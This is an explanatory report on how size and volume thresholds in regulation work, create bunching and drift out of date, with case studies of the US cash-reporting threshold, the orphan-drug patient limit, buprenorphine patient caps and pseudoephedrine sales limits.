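# The Durability of Size and Volume Thresholds in Technology Regulation

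## What size thresholds are, why lawmakers use them and how they go out of date

Banks, casinos and other financial institutions in the United States must report a customer's name, address and taxpayer number to the Treasury whenever that customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a single day. The US Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) traces the figure to a 1972 Treasury regulation. Nobody has adjusted it for inflation since.

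A size threshold is a number that decides whether a law or rule covers a product, an activity or a firm. The number may measure a weight, a sum of money or a volume, such as yearly sales or the number of patients a doctor treats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever passes it. It gives examples from many fields. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, places banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision. The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

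Most of these thresholds use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for what lawmakers want to control. The Treasury wants to find laundered money, which looks like any other money, so it counts cash. Bank supervisors use total assets as a rough measure of the damage a failing bank would do to others. Some proxies are very closely linked to the harm, such as the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which applies to the poison itself. Other proxies are linked to the harm only indirectly, and the more indirect the link, the more ways it can change.

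### Why lawmakers choose a number

The usual alternative to a numerical threshold is a standard, a general instruction that somebody must interpret. American banks work under both. Besides the cash reports, they must report transactions that may point to money laundering or other crimes. Dollar minimums apply to most of those reports too, but an employee has to judge what looks suspicious. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice, distinguishes rules, such as numerical thresholds, from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it judges what somebody did.

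A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone must study the matter and settle on a figure. A standard takes more work to follow and enforce, because people must guess how an official will later judge their actions, and the official must then decide case by case. A rule is written only once, so the extra work is worthwhile when the same question comes up very often. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million cash reports in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023, by GAO's count, and making a separate judgement on each would have been a very large undertaking. Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out what a command requires of them are more likely to act on it.

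Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. Much criticism of thresholds treats the two as one choice. A single number is a very simple rule. If lawmakers find it too crude, they can add a second number, an exception or a separate figure for a special category, and firms can still apply the rule in advance.

How early a firm can tell whether it meets a threshold depends on the quantity measured. Bommasani and colleagues call this point the determination time. A developer of an AI model can estimate the cost of building it at the budgeting stage, but learns how many people use it only after release. Lawmakers who want precautions during development therefore cannot base them on a count of users. A number also makes a rule easier to enforce, provided that someone other than the firm can check it. Where firms alone decide whether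 a rule covers them, "null compliance" may become widespread, and Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this danger with an earlier AI rule in New York.

Many thresholds exist mainly to spare small firms. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a firm needs the same legal advice, software and annual filing whether it sells a thousand units or a million. A compliance bill of $100,000 takes a fifth of the revenue of a firm that earns $500,000 and a five-hundredth of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Setting lighter duties for smaller firms is called regulatory tiering, and Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, worked out when it makes economic sense. In their model, the regulator taxes harmful activity, both the firm and the agency bear costs when the tax is collected, and firms differ in the managerial ability they can draw on. If compliance costs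 large firms less per unit, a tiered scheme can under certain circumstances be Pareto-superior to a uniform one, leaving some people better off and nobody worse off.

Numerical thresholds also make compromise easier. If one camp wants a limit of 100 and another wants 500, they can settle on 250, whereas a dispute over whether a product is dangerous has no obvious midpoint. But a figure that legislators reach by trading votes need not correspond to any particular level of risk.

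### Harm below the line, burden above it, and bunching

Risk usually rises gradually, so any single threshold leaves out some harmful cases and includes some harmless ones. Cash reporting has both problems. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs the reporting system, considers the $10,000 threshold much too high for some businesses near the Mexican border. Its order of September 2026 requires money transmitters, cheque cashers and currency exchangers in listed postal districts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest Border*, 2026). FinCEN's reason is that drug cartels are moving cash through the region.

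Investigators never look at most of the reports that banks file on transactions above the threshold. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. An unopened report may still describe a crime, so the figure does not measure how many customers were innocent. It does show that the threshold produces far more reports than investigators use.

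Thresholds also lead firms to adjust their size or products to stay on the favourable side, which produces a cluster there called bunching. French labour law imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, found many firms with exactly 49. From the size of this cluster, they estimated that crossing the threshold costs a firm about one year of an average employee's salary, paid once, plus a payroll tax of 0.04%. They also estimated that removing the rule would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3% if the number of firms stayed the same. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, studied the distribution of emissions among firms under California's carbon market and found a marked cluster near the exemption threshold after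 the rules took effect. About 40% of the firms qualified for exemption. Car weights also cluster where vehicle rules depend on weight.

Regulators respond by adding rules against evasion, and each one takes away a little of the simplicity that made the threshold attractive. For example, bank customers who want to avoid a cash report can split one large deposit into several small ones, a practice called structuring. In 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to add up related transactions within a day, and banks must now also file a suspicious-activity report on transactions that look deliberately split. Some filers GAO interviewed found the adding-up rules unclear.

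Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017) shows that bunching, in which firms stay smaller than they otherwise would, is sometimes not wasteful, although economists commonly treat it as waste. In the model, each unit a firm produces causes harm, which regulation reduces but does not eliminate. Complying costs each firm a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. Firms that produce no more than an exempt quantity avoid both the regulation and its costs. Firms therefore fall into three groups: the most efficient produce well above the exempt quantity and comply, the least efficient would produce less than that quantity anyway, and those in the middle limit their output to exactly the exempt quantity.

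If lawmakers raise the exempt quantity a little, a firm that had only just found it worthwhile to comply will shrink to the new limit. It will make fewer units, but each will be more harmful, so total harm can rise or fall. For example, suppose a firm makes 1,000 regulated units that each cause a harm of 1, for a total of 1,000, and that unregulated units each cause a harm of 3. Total harm falls to 600 if the firm shrinks to an exempt quantity of 200, but rises to 1,500 if it shrinks to 500.

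The same reasoning undermines the common argument that expensive rules call for generous exemptions. A firm on the verge of shrinking to qualify for an exemption earns the same profit either way, because the compliance costs it would save equal the profit it would lose on forgone sales. For that firm, only the change in harm matters. Higher compliance costs change which firm is at this point and how large it is, but Kaplow finds that this can raise or lower the best exemption. In some settings, the best exemption is zero however high compliance costs are.

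These results are in tension with those of Brock and Evans, largely because the two models make different assumptions about what the regulator can observe. According to Kaplow, Brock and Evans assume a government that can observe how productive each firm is, while Kaplow's own regulator sees only how much a firm produces. The second assumption is closer to the position of most agencies. However, Kaplow's favourable view of bunching holds only if harm falls when output falls. A depositor who splits $15,000 into two visits still moves the same amount of money, and a company that divides itself into two exempt halves may pollute as much as before.

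Harmful activity can also shift to exempt firms. Kaplow cites work on the United States suggesting that air quality suffered when production moved to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited. A firm that stays small also escapes environmental, safety, hiring and disclosure rules all at once, and the combined exemptions can distort its decisions far more than any one of them.

### Drift

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. Drift occurs when what a fixed threshold covers changes over time because the regulated quantity, or its link to risk, has changed.

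In one form of drift, growth carries more and more cases over a line that stays where it is. The pace is easy to calculate. If a quantity is multiplied by g every year, then after t years it has been multiplied by g^t. Setting g^t equal to k and taking logarithms gives the time a threshold takes to be off by a factor of k:

t = ln k / ln g

For a threshold set in dollars, the growing quantity is the price level. At 3% inflation, g is 1.03, and the threshold loses half its real value (k = 2) in 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. It loses nine-tenths in about 78 years.

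GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, a factor of 7.3 in 51 years. That implies average inflation of about 4% a year, at which a dollar threshold loses half its real value roughly every 18 years. The effect on coverage was larger than the change in prices suggests, because small transactions greatly outnumber large ones. If the $10,000 threshold had kept up with inflation, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

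In the other form of drift, technical progress lets risky products stay under the threshold, as can happen with artificial intelligence. Several governments use training compute as a proxy for what an AI model can do, because more of it generally yields a more capable model. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, in about two and a half years a developer could match today's model with a tenth of the operations (9 × ln 10 / ln 2 ≈ 30 months). A new model could then fall below the threshold despite being as capable as an older one above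 it.

A threshold can go out of date in both ways at once. Between 2010 and 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year while algorithms also improved. This makes the threshold awkward to correct. Raising it exempts harmless cases that growth has pushed above it, but also exempts more of the risky cases that progress has made smaller. Lowering it covers more of those risky cases, but also more harmless ones.

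US financial regulators have faced arguments for both higher and lower thresholds. While members of Congress pressed the Treasury to raise the cash threshold, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve had a proposal pending from 2020 to lower a related one. The "travel rule" requires financial institutions to collect information on transfers of $3,000 or more, and the proposal would have reduced that to $250 for transfers across borders. The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026) reports that FinCEN argued criminals were increasingly using smaller transactions. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, objected that a lower threshold would expose more ordinary payments to surveillance without a warrant. Both concerns were reasonable, but changing the threshold could address only one of them. The agencies dropped the proposal in November 2026, saying that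 more than five years had passed and the industry had changed.

### Updating routes and outcomes

An updating route is the legal way in which a threshold can be changed, and there are four.

- **New legislation** can alter anything, but it needs a majority and the consent of every veto holder, meaning any person or body whose refusal can stop a bill or rule. Governors and presidents are the familiar examples.
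- **An agency rule** is quicker where lawmakers have given the agency that power. In the EU the nearest equivalent is the delegated act, by which the European Commission changes limited parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects.
- **An automatic formula**, such as a yearly adjustment for inflation, needs no fresh decision.
- **A court ruling** can strike a threshold down or change its meaning, though judges seldom pick a new number themselves.

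Agencies may leave a threshold unchanged even when they can easily update it. The Treasury set the $10,000 figure by regulation and could have changed it that way at any time. A law that took effect in January 2021 required it to review the figure and report to Congress within a year. In September 2026, French Hill, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, complained that the report was years overdue, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the department was considering higher thresholds, along with some credit for banks that had known their customers for a long time.

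A fixed timetable for review seems to help. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval to meet. Formulas that adjust thresholds automatically avoid neglect, but they depend on an index that people accept. Statisticians have measured consumer prices for generations, but AI has no established equivalent. Some researchers have proposed one called effective compute, which would restate FLOP in terms of a base year to allow for better algorithms, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as the value.

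Lawmakers, agencies or courts may retain a threshold at the same number, revise the number, replace the threshold with another kind of test, or repeal it without a replacement. A common replacement is the case-by-case test, which judges each product, firm or deal on several factors instead of one number. Retaining a dollar threshold lets inflation lower its real value. The Treasury has retained its $10,000 threshold for more than fifty years, and in that time its real value has fallen by about 86%.

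The cases that follow come from medicine, air pollution, vehicles, telecommunications, electricity and AI. They were chosen to show variety and are not a random sample. Disputed thresholds leave more records, such as hearings, lawsuits and veto messages, than thresholds that work without dispute, so the share of these cases that ended in repeal or revision can't be used to estimate how often thresholds in general are repealed or revised.

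## The 200,000-patient limit for orphan drugs

An orphan drug is a medicine for a disease so rare that a company may not earn back the cost of developing it. The term dates from the 1960s, when Congress began requiring firms to prove that new drugs worked. Mikami (2017) reports in *Orphans in the Market* that doctors and pharmacists soon noticed firms abandoning medicines they had once supplied at a loss as a public service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before 1983.

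Congress responded with the *Orphan Drug Act* (1983), which at first set no patient limit. A disease counted as rare if it was so uncommon that a firm had "no reasonable expectation" of recovering the cost of the drug from US sales. This case-by-case test matched the problem closely, but it required the FDA to forecast a drug's costs and revenues years before anyone sold it.

### From a cost test to a head count

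The FDA had little to base such a forecast on. Mikami notes that firms did not normally give the agency their prices or development costs, and the National Academies' *Rare Diseases and Orphan Products* (2010) adds that they were wary of showing the government their internal projections. Still, the test was probably workable, since the FDA granted 42 designations in 1983 and 1984 and Congress did not change the definition until the end of October 1984.

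Marion Finkel, who ran the FDA's orphan drug office, suggested counting patients instead and proposed a limit of 100,000. During a break in a meeting with industry and patient representatives, Abbey Meyers of the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), a coalition of patient groups, asked her to double it. Meyers knew that the lower figure would exclude at least Tourette syndrome, multiple sclerosis and narcolepsy. Congress adopted 200,000. *The Orphan Drug Act Implementation and Impact* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2001) calls the figure "an arbitrary ceiling" that reflected the estimated numbers of people with narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. Neither account mentions any calculation of how many patients a drug needs to be profitable.

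The cost test remains as a second route. Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of drugs for rare diseases or conditions* (2015), a drug for a disease with more than 200,000 patients can still qualify if the firm has no reasonable expectation of recovering its costs. But Herder (2017), in *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?*, reports that nearly all of the more than 2,000 designations granted from 1983 to 2011 relied on the patient limit. According to Herder, the FDA at first required evidence that a drug would lose money but later assumed that it would.

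Designation brings a tax credit for clinical trials, which covered 50% of their cost until Congress cut it to 25% in 2017. Since 1997 it has also brought relief from the FDA's application fee, a benefit worth almost $500,000 in 2001. The largest benefit is exclusivity. For seven years after approving the drug, the FDA may not approve another firm's version for the same use unless that firm shows its version is clinically superior. Exclusivity originally covered only drugs that firms could not patent. Congress removed that condition in 1985, so qualifying under the 200,000-patient limit became worth much more within a year of the limit's adoption.

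### The 1990 amendments and the pocket veto

The FDA counts patients on the date a firm requests designation. If the disease later spreads, the drug keeps its orphan status. By 1990, several drugs that critics thought undeserving had orphan status because of this rule and the crude head count, and a House subcommittee examined three of them.

Perhaps 15,000 children in the United States took human growth hormone, far below the limit, but the drug cost $10,000 to $30,000 per patient a year. Genentech said it had spent $34 million developing the drug, and it shared a market of about $200 million a year with Eli Lilly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Battle Builds Over Who Manufactures Drugs to Treat 'Orphan Diseases'* (1990). Aerosol pentamidine, which treats a pneumonia common in AIDS patients, had received orphan designation when doctors had identified few people with AIDS. Erythropoietin,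 an anaemia treatment, had received it for one narrow use although its maker knew of others.

Henry Waxman, the Californian congressman who had written the original Act, introduced a bill with two main changes. Firms that had developed the same drug simultaneously could share the market, which would have helped the companies shut out of growth hormone. A drug would also lose its exclusivity once its patient population passed 200,000, which was aimed mainly at AIDS drugs. The limit would have stayed at 200,000, but Waxman wanted the FDA to keep applying it after approval.

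Genentech and Lilly lobbied against the bill, and excluded rivals such as Serono and Novo-Nordisk lobbied for it. Genentech had argued the opposite case in 1987, when it sued over the orphan status of Lilly's hormone. Among patient groups, NORD supported the bill, although it had opposed a broader version in 1987, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. But the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation feared that any change would discourage research on cystic fibrosis.

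Congress passed the amendments, but President George H. W. Bush pocket-vetoed them in November 1990. A president normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it with objections, and Congress can override the objections with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If Congress has adjourned and the bill cannot be returned, it dies unless the president signs it, and Congress must start again with a new bill. Losing the chance to override mattered in 1990 because the House had passed its version under a procedure that also requires two-thirds support (Pharma Intelligence, *Orphan Drug Amendments Passed by House July 30*).

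Bush gave his reasons in a *Memorandum of Disapproval* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). He called the Act a tremendous success, with 49 approved drugs and 370 in development, and credited this largely to the certainty of seven years' exclusivity. Under the bill, that period's length would depend on how fast the patient population grew and on whether other firms claimed simultaneous development. Bush also objected to applying the patient limit to drugs the FDA had already approved, because this would signal that the government might change the rules after firms had invested.

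The objection to retroactivity was the stronger of the two, but it supported only limiting the change to future drugs. The argument about certainty is harder to assess. A firm would have lost exclusivity under the patient limit only after its market had grown past 200,000 people, so the loss would usually have come with higher sales. But investors would have had to allow for a risk they could not control. The memorandum gives no estimate of how many projects firms would have abandoned.

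A Senate bill introduced in 1991 proposed a $200 million ceiling on an orphan drug's sales. Pink Sheet reported that the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, told senators the health secretary would recommend a veto. The bill died without a vote. The ceiling would have been easier to apply than the 1983 cost test because the FDA could have used actual revenue instead of a forecast. But it would have taken the reward away from the best-selling drugs, and the hope of large sales was part of what drew firms into the field.

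### How population growth tightened the limit

The limit has been 200,000 patients since 1984, and it was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026. In 1984 the United States had about 236 million people, so a rare disease could affect up to 0.085% of the population. The population is now about 342 million, and 200,000 patients are 0.058% of it. If Congress had written the limit as a share of the population, it would now be about 290,000 patients.

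The limit shrinks slowly as a share of the U.S. population, which has grown by about 0.9% a year. At that rate, the share takes about 78 years to halve. Inflation has halved the real value of the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold in less than a quarter of that time.

Gaffney (2014), in *As US Population Grows, Rare Diseases Become Even Rarer*, could not say how many diseases, if any, population growth had affected. Global Genes, a patient group, argues that diseases with more than 116,000 patients in 1983 would no longer qualify, but its own population figures imply a cut-off of about 141,000. Either way, few orphan drugs are for diseases close to the limit. The Inspector General found that the average designation in 2000 was for a disease with about 73,000 patients. HIV did pass the limit, and AJMC's *Assessing the Impact of the Orphan Drug Act 40 Years Later* notes that the FDA no longer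 considers it rare, but the epidemic grew much faster than the population.

Higher prices have changed the effect of the limit far more than population growth, which has made the test stricter for a few diseases near the line. Congress used the number of patients as a proxy for unprofitability, but a small market is unprofitable only if each patient brings in little money. Herder puts the usual price of an orphan drug at $100,000 to $200,000 per patient per year. At those prices, 5,000 to 10,000 patients, at most a twentieth of the limit, generate $1 billion in annual revenue. Higher prices have therefore made the test more generous for a great many diseases below the line.

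### Fitting a common disease under the limit

Firms can get under the limit by dividing a disease into narrower ones, a practice critics call "salami slicing". In comments to a 1992 Senate hearing, a witness pointed out that 6.8 million Americans had cancer but only an estimated 164,000 had ovarian cancer. A firm could therefore develop a drug for one cancer after another and obtain a separate orphan designation for each. KEI (1992), a group that campaigns on drug prices, has republished the comments.

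Genetic testing has made it possible to divide diseases more finely. Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2019) report in *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* that about 16% of orphan approvals from 2009 to 2015 were for subsets of diseases that firms had defined by a biomarker, a measurable trait such as a mutation. The FDA granted fewer than 100 orphan designations a year until 2003 and 476 in 2017.

A narrow subset of a disease can be genuine. If a cancer drug works only in tumours with one mutation, its market is small even if the cancer is common. Yin (2009), in *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, found that subdivisions of more common diseases accounted for half of the total research response to the Act. Without the Act, firms would have done only about a tenth of the work on those subdivisions.

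The FDA has tried to stop firms from defining a subset of patients merely to get under the limit. A 1992 rule required a subset to be "medically plausible" but did not define the phrase. Since 2013 a firm has had to show why its drug would be inappropriate for patients outside the subset, for example because it would be ineffective or too toxic. A firm with a drug that suits all 500,000 people with a disease therefore cannot qualify merely by testing it on the 100,000 most severe cases. Herder doubts that the rule, or the FDA's use of it, is strict enough.

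Even a strict version would leave a gap, because the FDA applies the limit to each disease separately and does not add up the patients whom one drug treats. A drug for five unrelated diseases with 150,000 patients each could reach 750,000 people and meet the test every time. The FDA's rules do limit the reward. The Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act* explains that exclusivity protects only the approved use, so a rival can still sell the same drug for another use.

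### What the limit buys

About half of the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2023 had orphan status. In claims from one large US insurer, Bagley and colleagues found that orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name drugs rose from 7.3% in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–2016. These shares count all sales of any drug with at least one orphan use, and they are approximate because the data leave out manufacturers' rebates.

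Many of those sales have little to do with rare diseases. Humira, an arthritis drug, was the best-selling medicine in the United States in 2017, with sales of $18.4 billion, and had four orphan uses. Bagley and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of its sales were for its common uses. They then checked whether each orphan approval had changed prescribing. Spending barely changed after the approvals for juvenile arthritis and for Crohn's disease in children, which suggests that those approvals added little new information. After the approval for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, the disease's share of Humira sales rose from about 1% to 3.5% in a year, so the incentive seems to have produced useful evidence in that case.

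Other drugs are approved first for a rare disease and later for a common one. Among cancer drugs approved for both, the median gap between the first orphan approval and the first approval for a common disease was only 1.3 years, according to *Reconceiving orphan drug market exclusivity as a conditional public-law entitlement*. A firm that expands so quickly probably had the larger market in mind when it applied.

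Critics conclude that the Act now rewards many drugs that firms would have developed anyway. Herder would remove the patient limit and have the FDA go back to judging whether the market neglects a group of patients because of rarity, poverty or some other cause. Bagley and colleagues are more cautious and accept that firms would develop fewer orphan drugs without special treatment.

Supporters point to the growth in approvals: *The Orphan Drug Act at 40* counts 38 approved drugs for rare diseases before 1983 and 882 by the end of 2022, for 392 diseases. Biotechnology and genetics advanced greatly in the same decades, so the rise cannot all be due to the Act. Patient groups have had reason to fear a return to the cost test, which NORD (2017) recalls there was "no objective way" to apply. Designation helps a small company raise money, so it needs to know whether it qualifies early on, when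 a patient count is available but sales figures are not. Most of the 37 patient groups interviewed for the Inspector General's 2001 review reported no problems with access, though they relied on insurers to pay. The review recommended no change to the law, but prices have risen a good deal since then.

### Europe, Japan and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Other governments copied the American idea but chose different tests. *The role of public health in rare diseases* cites a survey of 32 countries that found an average threshold of 40 to 50 cases per 100,000 people. The US limit, about 58 per 100,000, is still more generous.

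| | Test | Share of population today | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fewer than 200,000 patients | About 5.8 in 10,000 | 7 years |
| European Union | No more than 5 in 10,000 people | 5 in 10,000, or about 225,000 people | 10 years |
| Japan | Fewer than 50,000 patients | About 4.1 in 10,000 | 10 years |

The EU's limit is a share of its population, so the equivalent head count adjusts without a vote when the population or the Union's membership changes. Britain's departure in 2020 removed about 67 million people from the calculation and lowered that head count by some 33,000. Japan uses a fixed count, as the United States does, but its population is now shrinking, so its test becomes very slightly looser each year.

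Gaffney calculated that the American limit, as a share of the population, would fall below the European one once the US population reached 400 million, which forecasters then expected around 2050. More recent Census Bureau projections show the population peaking near 370 million late in this century, so that may never happen.

The EU also has a version of the later check that Bush rejected. Its orphan regulation of 2000 allows exclusivity to fall from ten years to six if, at the end of the fifth year, the drug no longer meets the criteria or has become profitable enough not to need protection.

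In 2025 Congress made the American limit more valuable to drug firms without changing it. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, negotiates the prices of some drugs on which it spends heavily, under a 2022 law. That law exempted drugs designated for only one rare disease, so a firm that sought a second designation could lose the exemption. The budget law of July 2025 extended the exemption to drugs designated for several rare diseases, provided that all their approved uses are for such diseases. The change applies to prices that take effect from 2028. It removes a reason not to study a drug in a second rare disease. It also means that the 200,000 limit now helps decide which drugs are exempt from price negotiation, which was not its purpose when Congress adopted it in 1984.

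The EU is also changing the reward. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on a reform of EU pharmaceutical law that would give most orphan drugs nine years of exclusivity. Drugs for diseases with no treatment would get up to eleven. The negotiators worked from the European Commission's 2023 proposal, which kept the prevalence threshold of 5 in 10,000. The proposal would also let the Commission set other criteria by delegated act for particular conditions that the threshold fits poorly, without new legislation.

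## Patient caps on buprenorphine and sales limits on pseudoephedrine

While the patient limit for orphan drugs stayed the same, two other American drug limits changed several times. The cap on how many patients a doctor could treat with buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, rose twice before Congress abolished it. Congress has also twice tightened the limit on how much pseudoephedrine a shop may sell to one customer, because this decongestant, used in cold medicines, is also the main ingredient of methamphetamine.

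### The buprenorphine cap from 30 to 275

Although buprenorphine is an opioid that some patients sell or misuse, the Drug Addiction Treatment Act of 2000 let doctors prescribe it for addiction from their own offices without registering as a specialised clinic. Doctors first needed a federal waiver, the "X-waiver", which required training and the capacity to refer patients for counselling. They could then treat at most 30 patients at a time. According to *Buprenorphine Prescriptions From Pharmacists Increased After Rule Change*, an article in the urgent-care journal JUCM, no other drug has ever had a federal limit on patients per provider.

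Congress made the first change with a 2006 amendment that let doctors move from a cap of 30 patients to a cap of 100 after a year. *At a Crossroads*, a history of the waiver, says the aim was to make treatment easier to get.

The second change was an agency rule, because the statute lets the health secretary alter the cap by regulation. In March 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a cap of 200, which it considered a conservative estimate of how many patients one doctor could treat well while keeping diversion low. Some of the 498 comments on the proposal called for a cap of 500 and others for no cap. Officials then re-examined the data and explained their decision in the final rule, *Medication Assisted Treatment for Opioid Use Disorders* (2016), issued by SAMHSA, the HHS agency for addiction treatment. In a 2013 survey, registered clinics specialising in opioid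 addiction, which have no patient cap, treated an average of 262 to 334 patients at a time. Officials chose 275, near the bottom of that range, because doctors' offices have less structure and supervision. But a clinic may employ several doctors, so its patient load is a poor guide to how many patients one doctor can manage.

HHS rejected several refinements to the cap. One commenter wanted it to depend on the share of a practice devoted to addiction, but the department preferred a figure per prescriber that it could monitor and enforce. HHS had itself proposed counting patients differently if they took new formulations that were harder to divert, but it dropped the idea after nobody supplied criteria for doing so. It did reserve the cap of 275 for doctors who had extra credentials in addiction treatment or worked in a practice that met certain standards. Some commenters asked why doctors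 who prescribed opioids for pain faced no cap, and HHS replied that the buprenorphine limit came from the statute.

### How many prescribers were near the cap

In *Monthly Patient Volumes of Buprenorphine-Waivered Clinicians in the US*, Duncan, Anderman and colleagues (2020) matched federal lists of clinicians with waivers to a representative sample of prescriptions from April 2017 to January 2019. Nearly half of the 55,938 clinicians wrote no buprenorphine prescription in those 22 months. The last two columns of the table cover only the clinicians who wrote at least one.

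| Cap | Clinicians with this cap | Share who prescribed | Median patients per month | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42,508 | 38.9% | 3.4 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 8,923 | 84.1% | 23.9 | 99.6 |
| 275 | 4,507 | 98.0% | 101.5 | 257.3 |

The typical prescriber was far below the cap at every level. In the 100-patient group, however, the busiest tenth had reached it.

Those busy prescribers provide most of the treatment. Schuler, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers*, cite research finding that the top 17% of prescribers accounted for over 80% of the buprenorphine dispensed in 2018. In their own pharmacy data, clinicians who averaged 30 or more patients a month rose from 7% of prescribers in 2009 to 16% in 2018. Most of the others had only one or two patients. A cap could therefore restrict treatment even if most doctors never reached it.

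HHS estimated that the 2016 rule might give 70,000 more people access to treatment, according to The DO's *HHS raises patient limit physicians can treat for opioid use disorders* (2016). Figures from Duncan and colleagues suggest that doctors used the higher cap more than that. Of the 4,419 active prescribers in the 275-patient group, a quarter treated at least 171 patients and a tenth treated at least 257. Together, these doctors were treating at least 115,000 patients above the old cap of 100 per doctor. The number of additional people in treatment may be lower, because some would have found another doctor and the data count a patient with two prescribers twice.

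Evidence on the earlier increase is less direct. *Association of Buprenorphine-Waivered Physician Supply With Buprenorphine Treatment Use* compares states quarter by quarter and covers people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Having two more physicians per million residents with the 100-patient cap was associated with 5.6% more buprenorphine prescriptions. But growing local demand may also lead doctors to apply for a higher cap. The Recovery Research Institute reports that the number of clinicians with waivers in California grew faster after the cap rose to 275. Congress opened the waiver to nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the same year, so the two effects are hard to separate.

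### Repeal in 2022

In April 2021 HHS excused clinicians with no more than 30 patients from the eight hours of training. ASPE, the department's policy research office, estimated that this added 5,830 clinicians with waivers by the end of the year. The effect on the number of patients was much smaller. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* compares patient numbers in communities in four states with earlier trends. By May 2022 the number was higher than expected only in Massachusetts, where the gain was 1.7%.

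Public health experts increasingly saw the whole waiver as an unnecessary barrier. Congress abolished it, along with the patient caps, in a December 2022 budget law. Any clinician with a federal registration to prescribe controlled drugs could then prescribe buprenorphine to any number of patients.

The number of prescribers rose much faster than the number of patients. By December 2023 more than 53,600 clinicians were prescribing buprenorphine, 11,500 more than a year earlier, according to a study by Chua and colleagues described in the University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*. The Associated Press (2024) reported that patient numbers rose about 2%, to around 845,000. These figures imply that the average prescriber went from about 20 patients to about 16. A time-series study summarised in This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025) also found more prescribers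 with fewer patients each. In Massachusetts, clinicians wrote about 7% fewer buprenorphine prescriptions in the year after repeal than in the year before, according to totals in *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts*.

The law removed the training, the waiver and the cap all at once, so these results cannot isolate the effect of the cap or show that it was harmless. Patients per prescriber would be expected to fall when thousands of beginners join, whether or not busy doctors took on more patients. The results are also harder to interpret because states had resumed checking who still qualified for Medicaid, the leading payer for buprenorphine, after suspending the checks during the pandemic.

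Insurance seems to have made a large difference to prescribing. Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) summarises Pew-supported research by a Rutgers University team. From 2018 to 2024, prescribing grew by 27.3% in states that expanded Medicaid during those years and fell by 2.1% in states that never did. Some states also require insurers' approval before treatment starts or restrict prescribing by nurses, and the end of the federal waiver did not remove those rules.

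### The pseudoephedrine limit from 24 grams to 3.6

Congress first regulated pseudoephedrine in 1988, when it covered bulk powder but not tablets. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg 2013) describes how methamphetamine makers responded to each federal law by switching to whatever it left out. The Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996 regulated retail sales of more than 24 grams but exempted tablets in blister packs. The Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000 lowered the threshold to 9 grams and kept the exemption.

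By 2004 police were reporting over 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents a year, a count that includes dump sites and seized equipment. Oklahoma restricted retail sales of pseudoephedrine that year, and by 2006 another 34 states had done the same. Congress followed with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in 2006 and also covered blister packs. It limits each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check identification and record each sale in a logbook.

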